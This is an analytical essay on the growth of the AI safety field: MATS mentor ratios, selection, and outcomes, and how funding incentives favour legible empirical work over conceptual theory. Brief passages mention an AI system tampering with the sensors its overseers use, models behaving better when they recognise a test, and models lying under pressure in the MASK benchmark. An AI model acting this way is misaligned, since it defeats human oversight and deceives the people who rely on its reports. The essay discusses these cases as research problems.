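SERI MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* says that some capable people stayed out of AI safety because they lacked contacts, peers, financial stability or a tolerance for risk. A paid place helps with all four, but this was the organisers' view, not a finding from a survey of applicants. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports a later survey of 123 alumni, who mentioned connections and a stronger résumé more often than new skills when asked how the programme had helped them. To learn whether money drew people in, a programme would have to ask applicants what they would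 do without a stipend, then check what the rejected ones did.

Funding probably did more to help people already interested in AI safety enter the field than to create new interest. This is mildly reassuring about newcomers' motives, but mentors may still lack the time to teach them.

### How mentoring limits growth

A mentor helps a newcomer choose a problem, notices when a project is going wrong and decides which results are worth following up. At MATS, mentors typically propose several projects, meet their fellows once a week and answer questions online between meetings. One mentor says on the programme's website that steering a project is easier than teaching someone to work quickly from scratch. Newcomers who already have technical skills therefore take less of a mentor's time, but they still need help with research judgement.

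Suppose a field starts with 50 mentors and three newcomers per mentor. Each mentor has six hours a week for mentoring. Funders double the number of places every year, but the number of mentors grows by only 25%. In the last two rows, programmes hold the ratio at three newcomers per mentor, and the number of applicants starts at 1,500 and doubles every year.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
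|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 50 | 63 | 78 |
| Places, if they double | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| Newcomers per mentor | 3 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Mentor time per newcomer each week | 2 hours | 75 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Places, if the ratio stays at three | 150 | 188 | 234 |
| Share of applicants accepted | 10% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

If places double, newcomers get less than half as much attention after two years, even though the growth in trainees looks like a great success. If the ratio of trainees to mentors stays fixed, supervision is as good as before, but programs accept a smaller share of applicants. The money that would have paid for the other 366 places has to be spent elsewhere or later.

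Holding the ratio fixed protects quality only if programmes reject the right people. In data from three cohorts, information in the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so selection is far from precise. The CodeSignal coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. These findings cover only admitted fellows, so the test might still identify applicants who would have struggled badly. But a programme that accepts 6% of applicants must be turning away many who would have done as well as those it took.

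### Fellows per mentor at MATS

MATS has mostly followed the second path, and its ratio of fellows to mentors has fallen. The table uses MATS's cohort pages (*Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*), its review of Summer 2023, the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, and an account of how MATS chose mentors for Winter 2024–25.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
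|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

At the largest programme, the number of mentors grew fourteenfold in four years, while the number of fellows per cohort only quadrupled. At least for that programme, this is strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry, which is that new entrants will outgrow the supply of mentors.

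However, the average number of fellows per mentor makes supervision look better than it is. In Winter 2024–25 the average was two, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, because popular mentors have more fellows. If one mentor has five fellows and another has one, the average is three, but five of the six fellows share a mentor with four others. In the previous cohort, the median fellow shared a mentor with only one other person, so supervision became more crowded by this measure.

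Many mentors also share fellows. The largest group in Summer 2026 included researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations. Each project had a primary mentor, and some had co-mentors who joined meetings as needed. Counting every co-mentor lowers the ratio of fellows to mentors, even if each fellow relies mostly on one person.

Meeting time has not increased to match. In 2022, mentors met fellows for one to two hours a week. In 2026, MATS told fellows to expect at least one hour a week, and some mentors hold that meeting with a whole group. With three cohorts a year, a mentor who takes two fellows at a time could supervise six a year, so mentors' yearly load can rise even if the ratio of fellows to mentors in each cohort stays the same.

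Fellows now get some of their help from staff other than mentors. MATS introduced full-time support staff in Winter 2022–23, and its research managers now meet most fellows weekly to discuss plans and obstacles. MATS reports that the median mentor in Winter 2023–24 said research management had saved them four productive hours. A mentor who met three fellows separately for an hour a week over ten weeks would spend 30 hours in meetings, so the saving is useful but modest. Research managers are also easier to hire than senior researchers, so paying for more of them is one way funders can improve supervision fairly quickly.

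MATS is also one of the better-supervised parts of the field. The FTX Future Fund's small grants to students did not automatically come with a mentor. If thin supervision harmed research in 2022, it probably did so more among people funded this way than at MATS.

### Who becomes a mentor

Many researchers want to be mentors. For Winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS planned to take only 80 fellows. For Summer 2025, 115 people applied. Kidd said that MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants for Winter 2025–26, compared with all of them in Summer 2022. If it accepted as many mentors as in Summer 2025, more than 200 people must have applied, equal to nearly a fifth of McAleese's headcount.

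Researchers have good reasons to volunteer as mentors. MATS pays for the fellow, so a mentor gets help with a project and gives only time. Mentors in Winter 2023–24 often said that mentoring advanced their own projects and gave them experience as mentors. These benefits partly fix the problem from 2021, when mentoring left an independent researcher with less to show in the next grant application.

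To choose among the applicants, MATS recruited 12 advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, policy groups and funders. Nearly every applicant received scores from at least three advisers, on a scale of 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted people who scored 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research areas. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from past fellows and research managers.

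MATS ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows, three fewer fellows than planned. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and MATS could not bring in enough other mentors in time. Many people volunteered to mentor, but those who both met the bar and had time were slightly too few even for 80 fellows. This suggests that MATS could not have doubled that cohort without accepting lower-rated mentors or giving the best ones more fellows.

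The ratings measure reputation among experts, which may not predict good mentoring. A new mentor has no past fellows whose work MATS can examine. As the number of mentors grows from 20 to 100, many must be new, yet they count the same in the table's ratio as people who have supervised dozens of fellows, such as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who has worked with about 60.

### Whether newcomers' work got worse

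MATS's leaders and some of its critics disagree about whether recent cohorts are better or worse than earlier ones. Kidd said that the bar had risen with every programme for four years. A commenter thought it obvious that the median participant had become worse, and claimed that half the participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently increased.

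The ratings give neither side much support. These are the averages from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Average rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 7.52 | 40% |

Mentors' ratings of fellows did not rise steadily or decline from cohort to cohort, although the number of fellows grew. The changes between cohorts are small compared with the differences within a cohort. In Summer 2024, for example, the middle half of the ratings ran from about 6.4 to 8.1. The ratings also may not reflect real changes, because mentors rate fellows they helped choose, and the mentors change from one cohort to the next.

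Each rating averages scores for knowledge of the field, research execution, understanding of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The average might not have fallen much even if fellows' understanding of AI risk had collapsed. MATS (2026) found that the four scores mostly rise and fall together, as if mentors formed one overall impression and applied it to all of them. A mentor who needs a good programmer may give high scores on all four to someone who has barely thought about why the work matters.

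One person who attended both Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 guessed that quality had gone down slightly, with fewer people who impressed them a lot but also fewer who were very incompetent. They had met some fellows with no particular concern about existential risk, although most were very concerned. This account sounds more plausible than either extreme, because stricter selection would remove the weakest applicants but might also exclude unusual people whose strengths don't show up in an application.

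One explanation for a decline, from the same discussion, has little to do with money. The first cohorts included people who had been interested in AI safety for years but had never had a programme to join. Once most of them had taken part, later cohorts relied more on people who had discovered the subject recently. This change would happen even if funding stayed constant.

Publication records are hard to compare across cohorts because older alumni have had more time to publish, but comparisons within a cohort avoid most of this problem. Fellows who do well can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding and mentorship. Among Summer 2024 fellows, 94% of those who seem to have taken this extension had published something, compared with 62% of the others. The extension group also had the higher publication rate in the cohorts before and after.

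| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 54% | 76% |
| Summer 2024 | 62% | 94% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 70% | 80% |
| Summer 2025 | 48% | 63% |

Longer support probably helps, since three months is barely enough to finish a paper. But MATS gives extensions to people who have already shown promise, so some of the gap would exist without the extra time. Publication is also weak evidence that a paper was worth writing.

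The Winter 2022–23 MATS cohort is a useful test of whether crowded supervision harms research, because it had 3.4 fellows per mentor and was almost twice the size of the previous cohort. MATS's page on the cohort lists eight papers with about 2,550 citations in total, including early work on steering language models by changing their internal activity. Crowding did not prevent influential research. However, the most cited paper, on chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had 19 authors, only one of whom was a fellow in that cohort, so its success may owe much more to the established researchers.

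### What alumni outcomes can show

MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Kidd earlier put the figure at 80% for alumni from before 2025 and said 10% had founded AI safety organisations or teams. The two employment figures cover different groups, so they do not necessarily show a decline.

Surveys suggest that the programme had a more modest effect on people's research. MATS surveyed alumni in 2024 and 72 responded, a rate of 46%. About a quarter said the programme had sped up a publication by at least a month, and 8% said it had made a publication's quality "much higher". People with successful careers may have been more likely to respond, and MATS warns that its later, voluntary survey had this bias.

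Almost all these figures come from MATS itself, which uses them to raise money, and they lack a comparison group. Someone strong enough to beat more than a dozen other applicants might well have entered AI safety anyway. If 60% of similar people would have done so without MATS, a figure of 75% means the programme changed the careers of about 15 in every 100 fellows.

MATS could make a rough comparison between the 126 people who received offers for Summer 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list, since mentors had ranked both groups. It could follow everyone for two years and adjust for the rankings. The groups are large enough to reveal a difference of about 20 percentage points in how many stay in the field, but not a small difference in research quality. Independent experts could compare the quality of the two groups' best papers without knowing who had attended.

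People who stay in AI also do not necessarily make it safer. A person who helped recruit at AI safety workshops from 2018 to 2020 recalled that their most obvious effect was on a participant who was initially uninterested in AI safety and, a few months later, took a job making OpenAI's systems more capable. This is only one anecdote, but a programme that measured success by whether participants went on to work in AI would have counted this one as a success.

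### Where the next mentors come from

Pessimists fear that newcomers without enough guidance will produce weak work or repeat what others have done. One commenter on Kidd's post compared rapid growth to "Eternal September", the period in the 1990s when new users joined online discussion groups faster than existing users could teach them the customs. Once growth passes a certain rate, newcomers no longer have time to absorb what the field knows and pass it on, and many learn from people who are almost as new as they are.

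Some new organisations may be repeating one another's work. Another commenter warned against starting a fifth company to evaluate models or a fourth lab for interpretability (the study of how models work internally). McAleese's list has ten interpretability organisations, six of which began in 2024. But several groups working on the same problem can check one another's results or try different methods. The list does not show how much the listed organisations' work overlaps, or whether poor guidance contributed to any overlap.

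Optimists expect paid places to produce future mentors. Marius Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow in Winter 2022–23 and then founded Apollo Research, which had 19 people by McAleese's count. Two years after his fellowship, he was one of the advisers rating MATS's prospective mentors. Jesse Hoogland, from the same cohort, founded the alignment group Timaeus. Kidd argues that growth will do more good in total even if average quality falls, and that programmes and forums can raise their standards if too many weak newcomers arrive.

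These examples show how quickly a newcomer can become a mentor, but the field's growth depends on how often this happens. The invented field from earlier, with 50 mentors and three newcomers each, needs 12 or 13 new mentors to grow by 25% this year if nobody stops mentoring. If newcomers take three years to become mentors and the field has been growing at that rate, the new mentors must come from a class of about 77 people, so one in six of them must become a mentor.

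Doubling every year would require 50 new mentors from a class of about 19 people. Even if all of them became mentors, the field would have to recruit more from elsewhere. Experienced scientists from other subjects already know how to supervise research, but they would first need to learn which safety problems matter.

Very close supervision also makes growth harder to sustain. If each mentor took only one newcomer a year, about half of each class would have to become mentors to sustain growth of 25%. Funders therefore need enough newcomers to replace and expand the current generation, but few enough that a good share of them become capable of teaching others.

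The supply of mentors also depends on whether alumni want to mentor. Kidd thinks the field gives too little status to founders and "amplifiers", people who make other researchers more productive, and that this drives some of them away. Kidd runs an organisation that does this kind of work and acknowledged the conflict of interest. Still, if funders reward only papers, a capable researcher has less reason to spend the third year of a career supervising someone else.

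### AI research assistants

AI tools could ease the shortage of mentoring by helping newcomers write code, find earlier work and fix failed experiments. Beginners often get stuck on these tasks between meetings. Mentors could then spend less time on technical questions and more on whether a project is worth doing.

But faster experiments produce more results to interpret. If a fellow used to finish one experiment a week and now finishes five, a one-hour meeting leaves 12 minutes for each. MATS is paying for more experiments. Its technical fellows in Winter 2027 can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, two and a half times their stipend. A newcomer with that much computing power and little guidance could produce a lot of polished but unimportant research.

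There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. Mentor ratings stayed roughly flat from 2024 to early 2026 while AI tools improved greatly, but too much else changed for that to settle the question. A programme could test it by giving some mentors twice as many fellows along with the best available AI tools, and having outside researchers judge the finished projects. If quality did not fall, the hypothetical field's 7.7 newcomers per mentor would be much less worrying.

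## Whether funding favours legible results over conceptual work

Even busy funders from outside the field can quickly check and compare papers, benchmarks and code, so a newcomer who produces polished but unimportant experiments may still win the next grant. Conceptual researchers often have little to show for years, and outsiders may struggle to tell a good argument from a bad one. Several people in AI safety think this difference has pulled the field towards easy problems. If they are right, a funding surge could pay for far more research but lead to little progress on the most important questions.

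### The complaint

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment theorist John Wentworth compared alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He explained the pattern with two imaginary graduates. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check its answers. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. Wentworth argued that as this process repeats, most of the researchers who remain in the field are like Bob.

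Wentworth accepted that the easy problems could be the right ones, since people like Bob would win out either way. Wentworth assumed, however, that these problems are mostly the wrong ones, and referred readers to other posts for the arguments. One later reviewer on LessWrong thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found the post insightful but thought researchers could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

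Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, went further, arguing that solving some safety problems can do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, and assumes they will not release a dangerous system while such a problem is visibly unsolved. Suppose researchers need five years to solve a legible problem and four years to solve an illegible one. A company waits five years, and by then both are solved. If extra funding lets researchers solve the legible problem in three years, the company releases its system a year before anyone has solved the illegible one. Dai therefore thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems easier for decision-makers to understand.

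The argument fails if leaders release systems despite problems they understand. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai also acknowledged an objection from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, that researchers may need to solve the visible problems of current models to learn how to solve the harder ones. Some obscure problems may also be obscure because they matter little. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists examples of obscure problems, such as whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy and whether a careful developer can win a race against careless ones.

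In May 2026, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun made a more modest complaint in *Dan Braun's Shortform*. He wished that the median safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and wrote that job and funding incentives work against this. In later comments, he agreed that the ambitious work he valued, such as agent foundations and deep learning theory, already had some funding. But he guessed that Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a brain-like AI system safe, could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company. Braun did not claim that grantmakers could easily change this, and thought that in any research field it would be hard to fund people with neither short-term milestones nor a visible record.

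### How incentives change what researchers do

Funding can change the field's research by leading researchers to switch to work that gets funded, or by keeping the people who already do that work while the others leave. Both may produce the same mix of papers, but they need different remedies.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists' standard account of the switching. It models a worker who divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the worker moves effort to it from the rest. A school that pays teachers for test scores, for example, may get better scores but less of what the tests don't measure. The best bonus for the measured task can be zero when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker would do some of it on a fixed salary.

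For a researcher, the bonus is a better chance of the next grant. Suppose that 100 hours of experiments raise that chance by ten percentage points and 100 hours of theory raise it by two. If both kinds of work are equally tiring, a researcher who cares only about the grant will do no theory, even if an hour of theory does three times as much good as an hour of experiments. A researcher who also cares about what the research achieves will do some theory, but less than they would on a secure salary.

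A funding surge could ease or increase the pressure to produce legible results. Longer grants and easier renewals ease it. But the same boom has raised salaries at AI companies, so a researcher gives up more income by staying with an unpopular idea. Researchers could therefore leave theory even if funders were completely neutral between theory and experiments.

Direct evidence that researchers switch from conceptual to legible work is scarce. A commenter on the forum post *PSA* suspected that many researchers do not think hard about what is worth working on, because funders will decide anyway. The Substack newsletter *Funding Anthropalypse* advises organisations seeking some of the coming Anthropic and OpenAI money to become "legibly excellent". Advice like this shows what applicants believe about donors, and some will act on it.

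Well-known researchers have moved in both directions. Alexander Turner went from theorems about power-seeking to experiments at Google DeepMind, while Christiano went from leading alignment at OpenAI to mathematical theory at ARC. Both had good reasons unrelated to grants, and both could find work easily. A better test would follow a few hundred ordinary researchers for several years and record whether they changed topic after a grant application was rejected.

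### How selection changes who continues

Funders' renewal decisions can shift the field toward experimental work even if no theorist switches to it. Suppose 100 theorists and 100 experimenters start in the same year. Each year funders renew the grants of 90% of the remaining experimenters but only 60% of the remaining theorists, who have fewer concrete results to present. After three years, 73 experimenters and 22 theorists remain, and the theorists' share has fallen from half to less than a quarter.

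In a fast-growing field, many researchers have not yet faced a renewal, so first-time funding decisions matter more. A simple model shows how a fair-minded funder can still fund very little conceptual work. In the model, empirical and conceptual proposals have the same distribution of true quality, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer sees the true quality plus a random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for empirical proposals and 2 for conceptual ones, which are harder to judge.

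A sensible reviewer gives less weight to a noisier impression. The reviewer sees *s* = *q* + error, where *q* is the proposal's true quality and the error has standard deviation *σ*. The best estimate of *q* is *s* / (1 + *σ*²). An impression of 2, which is very good, gives an estimate of 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 for an empirical proposal but only 2 / 5 = 0.4 for a conceptual one. The funder approves every proposal whose estimate exceeds its funding bar.

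The table shows the results for two bars, and for a hurried review that doubles both errors. An outstanding proposal here has a true quality of 2, better than about 98% of the others.

| | Bar of 1 | Bar of 0.5 | Bar of 0.5, hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical proposals approved | 13% | 29% | 24% |
| Conceptual proposals approved | 1.3% | 13% | 2% |
| Chance for an outstanding empirical proposal | 93% | 99.7% | 84% |
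| Chance for an outstanding conceptual proposal | 7% | 40% | 5% |

At the higher bar, the funder approves ten times as many empirical proposals as conceptual ones, although the two groups are equally good. The funder has no prejudice against theory and makes the best use of what its reviewers know, but it still rejects 93% of outstanding conceptual proposals.

When more money lowers the bar to 0.5, the ratio falls from ten to one to about two to one. The difference grows slightly, from 12 to 16 percentage points, but an outstanding conceptual proposal becomes about six times as likely to pass. A surge should therefore help conceptual work more than empirical work, if reviewers stay as careful as before.

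Hasty review can cancel the benefit of a lower bar. In the last column the bar is still low, but reviewers' errors are doubled, and conceptual proposals do almost as badly as they did at the high bar. This result depends on how haste adds error. If it adds the same amount to both kinds of proposal (an independent error with a standard deviation of 1), the funder approves 23% of empirical and 11% of conceptual proposals, so the ratio between them barely changes. Doubling the errors seems more realistic, because a reader can understand a familiar experiment in a few minutes but may need days to follow a new theory.

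In the model, rejection by another funder is also weaker evidence against a conceptual proposal than against an empirical one. At a bar of 1, a rejection lowers the expected quality of an empirical proposal by 0.22, but that of a conceptual proposal by less than 0.02, because nearly all conceptual proposals fall below the bar. An anonymous regrantor for Lightcone Commons takes a similar view in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*. The regrantor mostly makes grants of less than $50,000, favours ambitious theory and is not much concerned about funding projects that others have rejected. In the regrantor's experience, many of the best cheap opportunities go unfunded while donors give heavily to "high legibility prestigious projects". A commenter replied that other funders may have seen real faults. This is possible, particularly if they discussed the proposal with people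 who know the applicant, and the model does not account for such discussions.

### The mix of research over time

If funders have squeezed out conceptual work, its share of the field should have fallen as funding grew, and at first sight it has. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists technical organisations with their founding dates, staff and main subject. The table combines the groups listed under agent foundations with ARC, the only group listed under theoretical research.

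| | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of these theory groups | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| All technical staff | 110 | 264 | 620 |
| Theory groups' share | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| Share if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is left out of both counts | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The fall comes entirely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which McAleese lists with ten technical staff and treats as having closed its research in 2024. The other theory groups grew from 2 to 12 staff, about as fast as the rest of the field. The institute left research after concluding that it was making too little progress, so its departure is poor evidence that funders prefer legible results. The departure may also have discouraged others. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that many people decided every similar approach was doomed when the institute in effect declared defeat.

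These numbers are small and based on unchanging staff figures, and the dataset lists some theorists under other subjects. For example, Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, is listed under interpretability. Adding Timaeus, the similar group Simplex, Byrnes and the one person listed for ARIA would double the 2025 figure to 24, or about 4% of the field.

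Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a broader count, listing research agendas with rough staff numbers. It estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour during and after training. Most of its theoretical agendas have between 1 and 10 people each. The eight with estimates total between 14 and 73 people, though some people may be counted more than once.

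However, AI companies pay for most of the 500 people. They need well-behaved products and would employ these people whatever foundations did, so the imbalance reflects company hiring more than grantmaking. Even the smallest theoretical agenda, the learning-theoretic agenda led by Vanessa Kosoy, looks well connected to funders. It has about three people and four listed funders, including Coefficient Giving and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

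Published work looks less lopsided than staffing. Arb Research lists 65 outputs under nine theoretical agendas. The review's website lists 69 papers under five kinds of model evaluation, including 34 on measuring models' capabilities and 13 on their ability to act on their own. But Arb Research chose which outputs to include, and many of the theoretical ones are forum posts. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture work that someone can already write a paper about, so a count based on their list will miss the research that Braun and Wentworth worry about most.

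### Calls for proposals and large theory grants

A call for proposals shows what a funder wanted before it saw who applied. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the call for its Alignment Project, it said it had designed the project around subjects that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". AISI's *Our priority research areas* is ordered roughly from the most theoretical subjects to the most empirical. According to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, the list begins with cryptography, computational complexity, game theory, probability and learning theory, and interpretability and benchmarks come later.

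The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the total budget had grown to £27 million, enough for an average of up to £450,000 per project. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape the behaviour of AI systems. Another went to Stanford physicists who want to make the outcome of training more predictable and will test their method in large experiments. The first screen scored feasibility and "actionability" as well as innovation, so applicants with a clear plan still had an advantage.

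Part of the money came from OpenAI. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced £5.6 million for the project and called for "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" outside the company, in case today's dominant methods stop working as systems grow. The sum is very small for OpenAI, but the reasoning supports some division of labour, since companies can run large experiments on their own models and outsiders can work on ideas that a product team would never have time for.

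The largest funder has moved in the same direction. Replying to Braun, a Coefficient Giving employee could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for researchers using mathematics to seek stronger safety guarantees. The employee counted only researchers who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the forum literature well. The sum exceeded the cost of the foundation's two main calls for technical proposals in 2023 and 2024 and was more than a quarter of the foundation's technical safety grants in 2025, although the two periods only partly overlap. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* (2026) records a typical academic example, a $1.65 million grant the university received in May 2025 for work on AI safety and complexity theory.

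Resolution received the $160 million grant two months after that exchange. When it launched, Resolution noted that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory, and it planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. That would be at least three times as many people as in all the theory groups on McAleese's 2025 list combined.

Large theory grants arrived as money became plentiful, which fits the model's prediction that a lower bar helps conceptual work. But AI's progress in mathematics also made theory more attractive. Resolution based its plans partly on that progress, including AI systems' disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. If AI can do much of the proving, a funder would want to pay for more theory even if its bar had not changed.

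Nearly all of this money has gone to mathematical theory, the most legible kind of conceptual work. A referee can check a proof, and a mathematician has a record that other mathematicians understand. It is much harder to check a choice of definitions or a judgement about whether a whole line of argument makes sense. Dai quoted a philosopher who thought that philosophical problems in alignment were important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. The regrantor from Lightcone Commons doubts the academic grants for a different reason, believing that academics who have never engaged with the case for dangerous superintelligence tend to miss the main problems, however good their mathematics.

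### Experiments and feedback

The best reason to prefer empirical work is that experiments can prove a researcher wrong. A researcher learns within days whether a method stops a model from misbehaving in a test, while a theorist can spend years on a framework that turns out to describe nothing real. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted Christiano's mathematical work for this reason in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He wrote that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often through crude tricks, and expected progress in alignment to come the same way.

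Quick feedback is particularly useful in a surge, when many researchers are new. One reader told Braun that new researchers should probably not become much more ambitious. Beginners learn how to notice mistakes by working on narrow projects. Braun agreed, but added that people should know why they are doing narrow work.

However, progress in capabilities came where failure was easy to see. In the hardest alignment problems, feedback breaks down. In another of Wentworth's examples, a researcher, Carol, realises that a capable AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Experiments that rely on those sensors would then appear to succeed. Carol sees no way to begin without them, so she returns to an easier version of the problem. Resolution similarly argues that AI companies' methods may work wherever developers can observe the system, yet give no reason to expect the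 same behaviour on large tasks in the outside world.

Theory also gets some feedback, because a proof can fail and an experiment can refute a theory's prediction. Resolution considers these checks to provide more sources of truth than optimising a single metric does. It hopes to use both to filter out false progress when AI systems produce research in bulk. Its founders accept that they will be working with toy mathematical models, so even a formal proof about one will leave room for doubt about a real system.

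### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The value of an experiment's feedback depends on the quality of its measurements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test the field's measurements. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was, which would let developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

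They collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible (the first principal component). This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the test results. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

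A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Scores on two popular benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A funder who paid for higher scores on these would have been paying largely for something that AI companies were already improving for commercial reasons. The correlation was strongly negative for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, because more capable models knew more about dangerous subjects and so scored as less safe. One common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy followed capability closely, while another hardly did.

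A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. Truthful models, for example, are safer in some ways, whatever made them truthful. The finding is about what extra research money achieves, since a benchmark score that rises with capability anyway needs less charitable funding. The correlations also depend on which models the researchers included, and the study does not cover whether conceptual papers do any better.

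Some of the same researchers later built a benchmark that avoids the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. The researchers first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie only when the answer contradicted the belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The researchers had to decide what honesty means for a machine before they could build the test, and this conceptual work improved the experiment.

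Newer models create a further difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Good scores could again rise with capability, because more capable models are better at recognising tests. Arb Research's website lists 11 papers on models' awareness of their own situation.

### Ambition and interpretability

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, gave Braun the most direct reply. He agreed that jobs discourage ambition, since AI companies steer staff towards problems that matter now, but he did not think grants do. He was glad that ARC had tried its mathematical approach and that Byrnes was doing his work, and he pointed out that Byrnes had funding. But he could not think of an ambitious direction that the community should encourage more, and he thought LessWrong readers were too ready to believe in new ones. Redwood's research is mostly empirical and has received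 large grants, so he has a stake in the question as well as expertise.

Shlegeris's main example was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models. He thought it had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the talented people working on it could have done something more useful. He also thought its ambitious spirit had made the research worse. He wished researchers had been more careful in claiming progress towards their larger goals, or had turned earlier to pragmatic interpretability, which the website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems.

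Some evidence supports this view. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, tools meant to split a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, and gave them lower priority. The team later set out its own pragmatic approach. A negative result can still be useful, though, and DeepMind's researchers could report this one only because people had tried the method.

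Interpretability also complicates Braun's complaint, because it was ambitious and still attracted a lot of money and talent. The interpretability organisations in McAleese's list have 122 staff, a fifth of the technical field. That figure includes all of Anthropic's safety staff, and without Anthropic the share is 13%. Interpretability researchers could pursue a distant goal while regularly producing papers, tools and images of a model's internals. Funders may therefore accept ambitious work as long as it produces visible results. If so, the risk is that people mistake frequent results for progress towards the goal.

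Another commenter warned that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting findings that they cannot yet connect to a grand plan. On this view, funders should look for originality and let its importance become clear later, though originality would be no easier to judge from an application.

### How many people do conceptual work well

Funders may support little conceptual work because little of it is good. Wentworth thinks the hardest problems need roughly the technical ability of a physicist with some years of postdoctoral research, and he blames student recruitment for bringing in people below that level. The hostile reviewer of his post said it misdescribed the technical background of MATS fellows. Participants in the discussion with Braun doubted that good taste in another science carries over, and one thought MATS had struggled to teach it because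 nobody could tell whether fellows were improving.

An observer who sees only the approvals cannot tell whether few conceptual proposals are funded because good ones are scarce or because reviewers are poor at judging them. Suppose that conceptual proposals are worse, with an average quality of −0.5 in the earlier model instead of 0. At a bar of 0.5, the funder then approves 1.3% of them instead of 13%. It approves the same 1.3% at a bar of 1 when conceptual proposals are as good as empirical ones. To find out which explanation is right, a funder could pay for a random sample of the conceptual proposals it would otherwise reject and ask experts to assess the results some years later.

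If a shortage of people is the main cause, more money will mostly move the same people around. Resolution admits that its recruiting may worsen the shortage of experienced founders, and it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. It wants the field to create more positions for younger researchers with their own ideas. Without such positions, a large theory organisation could raise theorists' pay without adding many theorists to the field.

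If the main cause is that reviewers can't judge conceptual work, adding a second reader is a cheap remedy. In the model, at a bar of 1, a second reader who is as good as the first but makes independent mistakes raises the approval rate from 1.3% to 4.2% for conceptual proposals, but only from 13% to 14% for empirical ones. A funder short of reviewers should therefore assign second readers to conceptual proposals first.

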